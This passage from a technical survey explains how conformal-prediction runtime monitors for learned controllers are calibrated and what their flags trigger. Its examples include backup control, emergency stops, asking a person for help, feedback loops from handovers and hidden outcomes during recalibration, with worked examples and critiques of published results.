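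Both limits assume that the controller can always find an action that meets the required margin, even when the margin is largest. Wu and colleagues argue that a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering, provides such an action. The guarantee therefore depends on a reliable fallback.

They tested the method on four simulated systems whose dynamics changed over time, using tasks designed to reward leaving the safe region. The table shows results for one system, a car on a hill, with 10,000 steps per method and β = 100. Lower task scores are better.

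| Method | α | Steps outside the safe region | Average cost | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −0.00206 |
| Conformal PID | 0.1 | 5.90% | 0.00341 | −0.00205 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −0.00191 |
| ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −0.00194 |

At the same α, cost-aware ACI had about a quarter as many departures as ACI and a fifth of the cost, but a slightly worse task score. Wu and colleagues conclude that cost-aware ACI is superior. However, ordinary ACI with α = 0.01 did better on all three measures than cost-aware ACI with α = 0.1. Multiplying the penalty for severe errors makes the method more cautious overall, and on this system lowering α worked at least as well. These figures come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

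The stronger reaction may still help after a sudden change. On another system, with α = 0.5, the cost-aware version returned to the safe region after one violation, while ACI had ten over the same period.

### Retraining the predictor as well

A wider margin compensates for a bad forecast but does not improve it, so a monitor that relies on ACI alone may raise the flag most of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore combine ACI with *incremental learning*, which means training the model further on new data without losing what it learned earlier.

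One monitor that uses adaptive conformal inference (ACI) forecasts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five. It then computes the predicted clearance, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required distance. The score is the predicted clearance minus the actual clearance, which is known five steps later. ACI turns past scores into a margin, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than that margin. The monitor also saves cases with large forecasting errors. A program later sorts these cases into groups of similar movements and trains a separate predictor for each group. The monitor then uses the predictor whose group best matches the vehicle's current movement.

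Lin and colleagues' safety theorem covers only runs in which the monitor never raises an alarm. In such a run, the average probability of being safe is at least 1 − α, minus a term that shrinks with time. The argument used for the voltage flag applies to all runs and limits the long-run fraction of steps with a collision that the monitor failed to predict to at most α.

The tests used a small simulated racing car in a corridor and a simulated race car among other vehicles, with a target error rate of 10% and γ = 0.005. Coverage stayed within the theoretical limits, but this was not a demanding test, because the corridor runs had at most 200 steps and over 200 steps the limits allow an error rate of up to 20.5%. The share of safe steps dropped suddenly where driving was difficult, such as at sharp corners.

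The table shows the results in three altered conditions, with collisions as the failures.

| Condition | Miss rate, no margin | Miss rate, ACI | Miss rate, ACI and retraining | True alarms, no margin | True alarms, ACI | True alarms, ACI and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 21 distance sensor rays missing | 52% | 44% | 6% | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| Noise added to the distance sensor | 21% | 4% | 2% | 97% | 61% | 79% |
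| Up to five other vehicles instead of one | 18% | 3% | 2% | 71% | 54% | 59% |

With noise or extra vehicles, ACI caught nearly all the collisions but raised more false alarms, some of which retraining removed. With missing sensor rays, ACI missed 44% of collisions even though its coverage was within the limits, because the limits apply to all steps and collisions are a small part of them. Retraining cut the misses to 6%, but the share of alarms that were true fell from 92% to 76%. The new predictors had learned from runs in the same altered conditions, so retraining can help in this way only after the vehicle has driven in those conditions for a while.

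## What the flag triggers: backup control, stopping or human help

To prevent a collision that an alarm correctly predicts, a backup controller, emergency stop or human operator has to take over while the collision is still avoidable and be capable of avoiding it. A bound on missed failures guarantees neither condition unless the engineer counts an alarm as a miss when either one isn't met.

### The last useful moment

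In the voltage example, the monitor had to raise the flag early enough for the rule-based controller to keep the voltage within its limits. Suppose the learned controller has made a mistake, and the voltage is at 0.98 and falling by 0.004 a minute. After a handover, the rule-based controller needs two minutes to make its first correction, then pushes the voltage up by 0.006 a minute, which more than offsets the fall. The voltage drops another 0.008 during those two minutes, so to stay above the lower limit of 0.95, the handover has to happen before the voltage falls below 0.958, which it will do in five and a half minutes. A flag after six minutes would be correct, since the voltage would still be within its limits and about to leave them, but the rule-based controller could no longer prevent that.

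If the voltage were falling by 0.01 a minute, even an immediate handover to the rule-based controller would only slow the fall. The utility would need either a stronger fallback, such as disconnecting some customers, or a learned controller that avoids such situations.

In a Simplex system, the region from which the backup can recover sets the same kind of deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) takes a recovery deadline as a design input. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery controller. Its guarantee holds as long as a certified switch to that controller remains possible, so engineers need an accurate model of the recovery but not of the learned controller's behaviour.

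A late response can reduce performance modestly or severely. *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) disturbed a simulated robot and delayed the start of its recovery. The robot completed 73.3% of tasks with no delay, 65.8% with a delay of 10 time steps and 58.3% with a delay of 40. *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (2026) found a much sharper drop in a simulated mobile network that needed extra servers during a surge in demand. When the servers started immediately, the network served everyone. In a sudden surge, a delay of two seconds or more cut the share of legitimate users served to about 15%, however much weight the controller gave to serving them. In a gradual surge, a controller that gave high weight to serving legitimate users still served 88% of them at a delay of five seconds.

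The check also takes time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that making a decision, checking it and enforcing the result must all fit within one cycle of the control loop, so fast loops may have time for only a few checks.

### Building the warning time into the calibration

An engineer can include a deadline in the guarantee by calibrating on scores from a fixed time before each failure. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* does this with a warning time of 0.25 seconds. In the simulated manoeuvre, a pilot applies the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each, in an aircraft whose exact response is unknown. The flight becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity. A linear formula forecasts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings. The monitor scores this forecast by its distances to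 safe and unsafe examples, as Feldman and colleagues did.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 50 unsafe flights, repeated this with 10 different datasets and tested on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed below the bound. At the same permitted miss rate, a score based on the forecast sideways acceleration falsely flagged fewer safe flights than one based on the present acceleration.

No pilot reacted to these warnings. The guarantee covers the notice a pilot gets, but a safe outcome also depends on 0.25 seconds being enough and on aborting being safe. Most people need about that long just to press a button when a light comes on, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. An engineer could require one second of notice instead, and the bound on misses would still hold. But safe and unsafe flights probably look more alike a second before the failure, so the monitor would flag more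 of the safe ones.

In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) examine how many false alarms are unavoidable for a given warning time. Their method works with any trained controller. The user chooses the warning time and the tolerated rate of failures without a timely warning, and the method provably keeps the rate below that limit if calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. They also train the monitor to raise few false alarms. In small simulated systems, where a computer can work out the lowest possible false alarm rate, the monitor came close to that rate. They also tested the training method on a simulated walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles.

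When Katz and colleagues deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose in what they call a "relatively graceful" way. That is encouraging for the changes they tried, but the theorem doesn't limit how high the rate can go under other changes. Their guarantee also covers only the warning, not what the fallback does in response.

### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

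A fixed warning time works only if the same notice is enough everywhere. A delivery drone above an empty field can land at any moment, but one above a busy road must first cross it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore changes how the system behaves before any flag is raised, so that a safe fallback is always available. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

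Their method is for systems that use a neural network to work out their position from camera images. When the network fails, the controller has only *fallback measurements*, such as speed and orientation from internal sensors. A *recovery set* is a set of safe states in which a simple policy can keep the system indefinitely using only those measurements, as long as disturbances stay within known limits. For the drone, it could be all states in which the drone is motionless on the ground and away from the road, and the policy would be to leave the motors off.

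The engineer also chooses the largest tolerable error in the network's estimate, and any larger error is a *perception fault*. A higher limit forces the controller to keep bigger safety margins in normal operation, while a lower one makes it use the fallback more often.

At each time step, the system does the following.

1. The network estimates the state, and the monitor computes an anomaly score.
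2. If the monitor raises no flag, the controller looks for a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan may use only the fallback measurements. It must respect all safety limits and end in the recovery set, for every tolerable estimation error and every permitted disturbance.
3. The controller carries out the shared first action.
4. If the monitor raises the flag at the next step, the controller ignores the new estimate and follows the rest of the previous fallback plan. Once in the recovery set, it uses the recovery policy.

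The fallback stays available because both plans share the same first action. After that action, the system is where the fallback plan would have put it, within the errors the plan already allowed for. If the network then fails, the rest of the fallback plan still works because it came from an estimate made before the fault. If the network is still reliable, the controller looks for a new pair of plans. At least one acceptable fallback plan must exist, since the controller can follow the rest of the old one and then take one step of the recovery policy. Repeating this argument at every step shows that the system always stays within its limits, provided that it had a valid plan at the start and the monitor flags every perception fault.

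Sinha and colleagues first tested the planning alone, using a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. The drone had to cross a road, and its vision could fail. It slowed down and stayed able to land on the near side until it found a fallback plan that reached the far side, then crossed. A comparison controller looked for a fallback plan only after the vision had failed. By then the drone could not reach a safe landing spot, and it came down on the road.

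### From a calibrated flag to a safe run

With a real monitor, the safety argument fails if the monitor misses a perception fault. The monitor checks at every time step, but Sinha and colleagues avoid the usual problem of repeated checks by calibrating on one score per run, the anomaly score at the first faulty step. A flag at that step or earlier is in time, so only the miss rate at that step matters, as with Feldman and colleagues' error states.

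The calibration uses the miss-rate algorithm of Luo and colleagues, with the direction reversed because high anomaly scores mean danger. Let *A* be the list of scores at the first fault, with one entry for each calibration run that had a fault, and let δ be the risk setting. Then the whole system stays within its limits for the entire run with probability at least

1 − δ − 1/(|*A*| + 1) − TV.

The term 1/(|*A*| + 1) comes from that algorithm's rounding. TV is the total variation distance between the first faults in calibration and those in operation. With 49 faults, δ = 3% and no shift, the total risk is 5%, so the bound is 95%.

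The bound is cautious when faults are rare, because a run without a perception fault is safe in any case.

Calibration runs must come from the conditions of deployment because of the TV term. If an engineer calibrates only in rain and fog, but snow later causes 30% of faults, the TV distance could be as high as 0.3, and the guaranteed probability of a safe run would fall from 95% to 65%. Sinha and colleagues say nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions. They recommend a few trial runs in each new setting, for example in Europe if the network learned from images of American runways.

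The trial runs must also use the same controller, because a different one would take the aircraft to other places, where the camera would record other scenes. Sinha and colleagues therefore collect the data with Fallback-Safe MPC and a supervisor that has access to the true state and triggers the fallback exactly when the first fault occurs. Until a fault or a flag occurs, a later run with the calibrated monitor follows the same rules as these trials. If the mix of weather and other conditions is also unchanged, the TV term is zero. The trials are safe because the supervisor never misses a fault, but they need equipment that measures the true state.

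### The taxiing test

The test of the full method used a realistic flight simulator, in which an aircraft taxied down a runway at a constant target speed and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera. It had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the weather in the test could turn bad during a run. In an earlier demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

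An error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees counted as a perception fault. A second network, trained to compress and rebuild clear-morning images, provided the anomaly score because it rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly. The fallback was to brake to a stop, and the recovery set was the set of stopped states.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others with the same mix of weather. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk level, and the false alarm rate was close to zero even at a total risk of 5%. At a risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Without the fallback, more than 80% of the aircraft that braked would have left it.

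That last figure also means that up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. This is consistent with the low false alarm rate, which counts only flags in runs without a perception fault. The monitor bounds missed perception faults rather than accidents, and an aircraft can briefly have a large estimation error and still stay on the runway.

The method's main practical attraction is its small calibration set of 100 runs, compared with the 40,000 images used in training. However, the test conditions were favourable. The weather mix was identical in calibration and testing, so the TV term was zero by design. A taxiing aircraft also has an unusually easy fallback, because it can brake without a camera and safely stay stopped. A grid operator has no equivalent, because stopping would cause a blackout. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after a flag, so a brief burst of rain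 ends the run.

### Rejecting risky movements

Some monitors check each planned movement before the robot carries it out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. A second network estimates the probability of failure in the predicted scenes. If that probability is too high, a program called a *shield* rejects the movement and keeps the arm still as a fallback.

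In a test by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling rice was a failure. The world model with only a camera could recognise a spill but not predict one. It gave a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. They recorded 50 spills and set the threshold for a miss rate of 12%. The camera-only shield then had to reject any movement with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more. With a touch sensor on the gripper, which helps to tell a full bottle from an empty one, the threshold was 24%.

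| Shield | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each entry covers 50 runs, so 14% is seven spills, one more than the target, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Calibration made the two shields equally safe, but the camera-only shield achieved this by stopping nearly every pour, full or empty.

The guarantee covers only the decision to reject a movement. Kim and colleagues ended each run as soon as the shield intervened, so the test does not show what would have happened afterwards. Keeping the arm still is safe if the bottle is upright, but perhaps not if it is already tilted and the rice is sliding.

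In another experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The fallback was itself a learned policy. A version trained only on ordinary camera images often stepped in well before the limit, but it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. When the world model also had to predict infrared images, which show temperature, during training, the fallback lifted the pan every time, even though it still had only the ordinary camera during operation. In a related simulation, a vehicle on a hot surface looked burnt only after driving off it. The learned fallback stopped the vehicle on the surface, where the camera could not show the damage.

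Such results are a reason for caution about any learned fallback, including the unverified safe policy in the adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues.

A shield can also leave the system with no permitted action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to list the states the system might be in, and permits only actions that are safe enough in all of them. For example, a robot might be unable to tell whether a person is to its left or its right. Each possibility has a safe direction, but no direction is safe for both. In the paper's experiments, every state had at least one permitted action on its own, but the system sometimes got stuck because no action was permitted in all the listed states. Higher coverage made the lists longer. This reduced failures but left the system stuck more often, which is also a failure if standing still is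 dangerous.

### Fallbacks that cause failures

A fallback can also ruin a run that would have gone well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied this with language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention changes the success rate by

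*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

so it helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

Their monitor scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or gave the agent a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut one agent's success rate from 64% to at best 38.5%. On simulated household tasks, where another agent failed about 89% of the time in a pilot test, intervention rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. The formula puts the break-even failure rate at 82%, so intervention should have helped slightly. In the full test, it raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

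These agents had to continue their own work after an interruption, which is harder than handing over to a separate controller, but the formula applies to any fallback. Suppose the utility's learned controller fails on one day in 100, the monitor misses 5% of failures, and the rule-based controller prevents 90% of those flagged. Then *r* is 0.855, and handovers prevent more failures than they cause only if they cause failures on fewer than 0.86% of good days. To stay under that limit, the rule-based controller can fail on up to 17% of the good days it takes over if the false alarm rate is 5%, but on only 2.9% if the rate is 30%. A strict bound on misses can therefore make the system less safe if it leads to many false alarms and the fallback is mediocre.

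*AEGIS* (2026), a monitor that hands a robot over to a backup, limits this kind of harm with fixed rules. It blocks every handover in the first fifth of a run and allows handovers in at most about 5% of steps. These rules can add misses but not false alarms, so an engineer who wants a bound on misses would have to calibrate with the rules in place.

### Asking a person

Some of the hardest cases for a backup controller, such as an ambiguous instruction, are easy for a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method in which a robot asks for help when conformal prediction leaves more than one possible action. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists up to four possible actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each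 a confidence. KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is above a calibrated threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If both bowls remain, it asks which one to use.

Each calibration example is a situation with a known right answer, and its score is 1 minus the model's confidence in that answer. With a tolerance of 15%, the right action is among the remaining options at least 85% of the time. If the person always picks it when it is there, the robot chooses correctly at least that often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo treats the whole task as one example and uses the lowest confidence the model gave to a right answer at any step.

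Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the guarantee would hold for the threshold in use. By the Beta calculation, being that confident of an error rate below 15% with their 400 calibration cases requires a target of about 11%. Labelling 400 single-step cases took about an hour and a half.

In the kitchen test with a real robot, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of runs. It chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% when the robot never asked. But it completed the task in only 76%, below the 85% target, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the plan. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that the actions succeed and that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. *LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by accounting for whether actions are feasible, so that the confidence better reflects whether the task will succeed.

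With a weaker score, the robot asks for help more often instead of making more errors. With an older language model that favoured some answer letters over others, planning still succeeded in 87% of cases, but the robot would have asked for help in 86%. In a multi-step sorting task with a 75% target, the robot asked at least once in 92% of runs, so someone had to be available for nearly every run.

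KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly. If people gave a wrong answer to one question in 20, the kitchen robot's failure rate could rise by more than 3 percentage points, and the calibration would not account for it. An engineer could account for such errors by calibrating on answers from real operators, provided that the operators answer as carefully on the job as they did during calibration.

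Finally, a person needs time to respond to a flag, so the controller needs a safe fallback in the meantime. A robot in front of a microwave can stand still, but a voltage controller needs an automatic fallback that keeps the grid safe as demand changes. If a storm raises flags at 100 sites and a control room can handle ten an hour, the last site waits ten hours, while the deadline in the voltage example was five and a half minutes.

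## When the flag changes the data

Each handover also changes what the monitor records next. The threshold determines when the fallback takes over, and the fallback brings the system into different states than the learned controller would have, which changes the later scores. If an engineer recalibrates on these scores, the new threshold is based on data that depend on the old one, and using it would change the data again.

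One simple arrangement avoids this circularity. Suppose the utility calibrates on days when the learned controller ran without a monitor, and the rule-based controller keeps control until midnight once it takes over. Until the first flag, a new day unfolds as it would have without the monitor. The monitor therefore raises a flag on exactly the days when the score would have exceeded the threshold had the learned controller stayed in charge, so the guarantee holds. Sinha and colleagues relied on the same fact when they calibrated with a supervisor that knew the true state.

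A flag changes the data that later flags depend on if control returns to the learned controller the same afternoon, or if the fallback leaves the batteries at a different charge for the next morning. The calibrated number also changes that data if the engineer builds it into the controller as a safety margin, because it then affects every action.

### A safety margin that makes a safe system unsafe

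Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. The state is a single number *x*, and the system is safe as long as *x* is at least 0. The controller chooses an input *u*. According to the engineer's model, *x* changes at the rate *u*. In reality, it changes at the rate

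−(1 + *x*)*u*,

so the model has the direction backwards, and its error has size (2 + *x*)|*u*|.

1. For calibration, each run starts at a random *x* between 0 and 1, and the controller always applies *u* = −*u*₀. This makes *x* rise, so every run is safe.
2. The score is the largest model error during the run. It occurs at the final time *T* and equals *u*₀(1 + (1 + *x*₀)e^(*u*₀*T*)), where *x*₀ is the starting state.
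3. The margin *r* is the value that a share 1 − α of scores do not exceed, which is *u*₀(1 + (2 − α)e^(*u*₀*T*)). With *u*₀ = 0.3, *T* = 2 and α = 0.1, the scores range from 0.85 to 1.39, and *r* is 1.34.
4. The engineer now adds a *control barrier function*, a rule that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. The predicted rate, minus *r* to allow for model error, must be at least −γ*x*. The new controller stays as close to −*u*₀ as this rule permits, so it applies *u* = max(−*u*₀, *r* − γ*x*).

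If the model error never exceeded *r*, *x* could approach 0 but never cross it. But with γ = 0.5, the new input lies between 0.84 and 1.34 for every starting state. A positive input lowers *x*, and every run leaves the safe region before time 1.2. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, which is higher than any calibration score. The probability that the error stays within the margin is 0% instead of the intended 90%, and the probability of a safe run falls from 100% to 0%.

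Exchangeability fails at step 4 because the engineer has replaced the controller, and the calibration runs are exchangeable only with further runs of the old one. More data would not help, because *r* is already the exact quantile. A larger margin would not help either, because at *x* = 0 the controller applies *u* = *r*, and the model error there is 2*r* for any value of *r*.

The example is extreme because, in it, a more cautious controller pushes the system harder toward danger. With a roughly correct model, a larger margin would normally help. But the example still rules out any general theorem that a conformal error bound remains valid once the controller uses it.

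### Small updates and a budget for shift

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the controller in small steps and allowing for the effect of each step in advance. Their method uses *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which raises the threshold by the most that a limited disturbance could add to a score. Here the disturbance is the change of controller.

Let κ be a number such that changing the margin by some amount changes the score of a run from the same starting state by at most κ times that amount. At each round, the engineer runs the current controller, with margin *r*ⱼ, from random starting states and computes a conformal threshold *q* from the scores. The next margin *r* must satisfy

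*r* ≥ *q* + κ|*r* − *r*ⱼ|.

The last term allows for the shift. It depends on the new margin, so the engineer has to solve for *r*. With κ = 0.3, a current margin of 2.0 and *q* = 1.6, the smallest solution is 1.69, compared with 1.6 if the engineer ignored the shift.

The method works because each run of the new controller can be compared with the run that the old controller would have produced from the same start. If the old run's score is at most *q*, the new run's score is at most *q* plus the budget. The starting states come from the same distribution in both rounds, so the guarantee extends to the new controller. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, one of its runs is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

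That confidence applies to one update. With δ = 5%, the risks over 20 updates add up to 100%, so the theorem gives no assurance that all 20 margins are good. An engineer who wants that assurance has to use a much smaller δ.

The assumptions are also demanding. The system must respond smoothly to its state and input, with a known limit on how steeply the response can change, and every run must stay within a bounded region. The simple formula for the new margin needs κ below 1, and the proof that the margins settle down needs κ below 1/3. In the example above, κ is at least 2, so the formula does not apply. The bound on κ also grows exponentially with the length of a run. If small differences between two runs grow at a rate of 1 per unit of time, lengthening the run from 2 units to 10 multiplies the bound's main term by about 3,400. A utility would therefore struggle to use this method on runs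 that last a whole day.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to cross a maze of 17 obstacles, with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs per round and κ = 0.3. The margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 within about two rounds. The model error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating each round without a budget gave 87.2%, and calibrating only once gave 66.8%. All three methods kept every run safe, so the test shows a more reliable error bound but no difference in collisions. The 99.8% partly reflects the method's caution, since it uses the 198th smallest score to get 95% confidence from 200 runs, while ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 181st.

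The same circularity arises when other people or vehicles react to the controller. The group's earlier *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies this kind of budget to that case. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead recalibrates repeatedly until the controller and the reactions to it stop changing. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that work on iterative calibration proves convergence to such a fixed point, but not coverage after each update.

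### Ten days with hidden outcomes

Even if the system behaves the same under every threshold, recalibration has another problem because once the fallback takes over, nobody sees whether the learned controller would have failed. The earlier calculations for adaptive conformal inference depend on knowing this outcome.

Suppose the utility looks back at ten days in a stormy month, when its monitor flagged any score above 6. The table sorts the days by score. The utility can't see the third-column entries for the five flagged days.

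| Score | Flag | Would the learned controller have failed? | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | No | No | Good day |
| 3.0 | No | No | Good day |
| 3.8 | No | No | Good day |
| 4.5 | No | Yes | Failure |
| 5.2 | No | No | Good day |
| 6.3 | Yes | No | Handover, voltage within limits |
| 6.9 | Yes | Yes | Handover, voltage within limits |
| 7.4 | Yes | No | Handover, voltage within limits |
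| 8.1 | Yes | Yes | Handover, voltage within limits |
| 9.0 | Yes | Yes | Handover, voltage within limits |

The monitor caught three of the four failures, but the only failure on record is the one it missed. This always happens when the fallback works, because the fallback prevents the failures that the monitor catches. An engineer who calculated the miss rate from these records would get 100% instead of 25%.

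If the engineer recalibrates on good days with a false alarm tolerance of 20%, the result depends on how the engineer treats the flagged days.

| Treatment of flagged days | Good days used | New threshold | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes known | 6 | 7.4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Counted as good days | 9 | 8.1 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Left out | 4 | 5.2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

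Counting flagged days as good raises the threshold, because every failure that the fallback prevents makes a high score look harmless. This bias grows as the fallback improves. Leaving the flagged days out lowers the threshold at each recalibration, because all the remaining scores are below the previous threshold. Calibrating on failures is no better. With the true outcomes and a tolerated miss rate of 20%, the threshold would be 4.5, the lowest of the four failure scores, but with only the single failure on record, the rule has to flag every day.

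*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange extra care for the patients it marks as high-risk, fewer of them return, so its warnings look less accurate than they are and its all-clears look more accurate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes the same effect with sepsis alerts that lead doctors to give antibiotics sooner.

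Statisticians can often correct such a bias by reweighting, but only if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Doctors sometimes ignore warnings, so some flagged patients do go untreated. Reweighting doesn't work for a monitor with a fixed threshold, because it always switches away from the learned controller above the threshold and so its records contain no days there with that controller in charge.

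### Finding out what would have happened

The safest remedy is to let the learned controller run in the background during a handover and record the commands it would have given. These commands alone do not show what would have happened under the controller, because after the first few minutes it is responding to voltages that the fallback produced. The engineer has to simulate the rest of the day from the moment of the handover, using the recorded demand and sunshine. The simulation is fairly credible for voltage, since customers' demand depends only slightly on the regulator settings, but less credible for a robot among pedestrians. The engineer can check the simulator against unflagged days, but it is most likely to be wrong on the flagged days because they are unusual.

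The alternative is to ignore some flags at random. If the utility leaves the learned controller in charge on one flagged day in ten, each of those days can be counted ten times in the recalibration, which removes the bias. With both error rates at 5% and a failure on one day in 100, the utility has about 21 flagged days a year, so it would ignore about two of them a year and have about one extra failure every three years. The fallback could probably have prevented each of these failures, and collecting 19 of them would take 55 years. The extra failures might be acceptable if each one means an hour of slightly low voltage, but not if it means a blackout.

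The utility can reduce the risk by stopping each trial when the voltage reaches 0.958, the last point at which a handover still works in the earlier voltage example. If it then defines a failure as reaching 0.958 instead of 0.95, it can record failures without letting the voltage reach 0.95. On some of the days it counts as failures, the voltage would have recovered without help, so the threshold will be somewhat too cautious.

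### Conformal methods for partial feedback

Random checks also make it possible to keep adjusting a threshold online. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that a person corrects only some of the time. Its update resembles adaptive conformal inference but adjusts the threshold directly. The threshold stays unchanged when the outcome is hidden, and otherwise the step is divided by the probability *p* of seeing the outcome. An outcome with a 10% chance of being seen therefore moves the threshold ten times as far, which compensates on average for the nine in ten that go unseen.

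For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step size γ, the gap between the error rate and its target after *T* steps is at most

(1 + γ/*p*)/(γ*T*).

With γ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of 1 percentage point takes 2,100 steps if every outcome is visible, 3,000 if *p* is never below 10%, and 12,000 if it can be as low as 1%. The threshold also becomes erratic. With a 5% target, observing one error that had a 10% chance of being visible raises the threshold by 0.475, almost half the range of the scores. The proof averages over which outcomes are visible, so *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes the guarantee as one on the expected error rate, and a particular utility could have a higher error rate than the guarantee suggests.

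Other methods assume a different pattern of hidden outcomes, and an engineer has to check that the pattern matches the system. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) covers a search program whose user can confirm the right document only if it is among the results. Its guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops that requirement and proves long-run coverage even against an opponent who reacts to past decisions.

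*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that learns the right answer only when it passes a case to an expert. Over *T* cases, it does this at random in a share *T*^(−1/3) of them, which is 10% for 1,000 cases and 1% for a million. Expected coverage falls short of a chosen level by an amount that also shrinks like *T*^(−1/3). In the voltage problem, by contrast, the outcome is visible only when nobody intervenes. The method could probably be adapted, but a random check would then mean leaving a doubtful controller in charge, which is much worse than taking up an expert's time.

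A utility can avoid some of the difficulty by promising a limit on the share of unflagged days that end in failure. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes methods that set a similar limit for a model that can abstain, bounding the share of wrong answers among the questions it answers. The utility's share was one in five in the table, and it can be calculated without any hidden outcomes. The utility can also calculate what the share would have been with a lower threshold, but not with a higher one, because the learned controller would then have run on some of the flagged days, and its outcomes on those days are hidden.

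### Loosening the threshold gradually

Machine learning researchers call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with the most cautious threshold and loosen it in steps. Before each step, the engineer adds up the average loss that the new threshold would have had on the latest data, an allowance for chance, and τ times the size of the step. The engineer takes the step only if the total is at most the tolerance α.

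Suppose α is 5%, the allowance for chance is 1 percentage point, τ is 0.5, and the threshold runs from 0 to 1. The loss is zero at the most cautious setting, so the first step can be at most 0.08. Later steps get shorter as the measured loss uses up the tolerance, and the procedure stops when they become too small to matter.

The method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that every threshold used along the way keeps the expected loss within α and that the final threshold is not much more cautious than necessary. This guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the true sensitivity, which is how fast the distribution of losses changes as the threshold moves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity is typically unknown and has to come from knowledge of the problem.

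They tested the method on credit applications, simulating applicants who lower their apparent risk when doing so would win approval. Half the applicants in the sample were bad risks, the tolerance was 30%, and each step used 2,000 cases. Risk stayed under control when τ was large enough, and also for some smaller values. At one case a day, the utility would need five and a half years to collect 2,000 cases for each step.

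The method assumes that the engineer learns the true outcome of every sampled case, so it does not solve the problem of hidden outcomes. A utility that began by flagging every day would never see the learned controller run and would have no data for the first step. It would also need simulations or random trials.

### Retraining the controller

Retraining the controller changes the data more than setting a new threshold does. The old calibration set describes the old controller, and using it to choose among new controllers adds the same bias as using it to choose between forecasting models. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead use the old data to decide how far a new controller may depart from one known to be safe.

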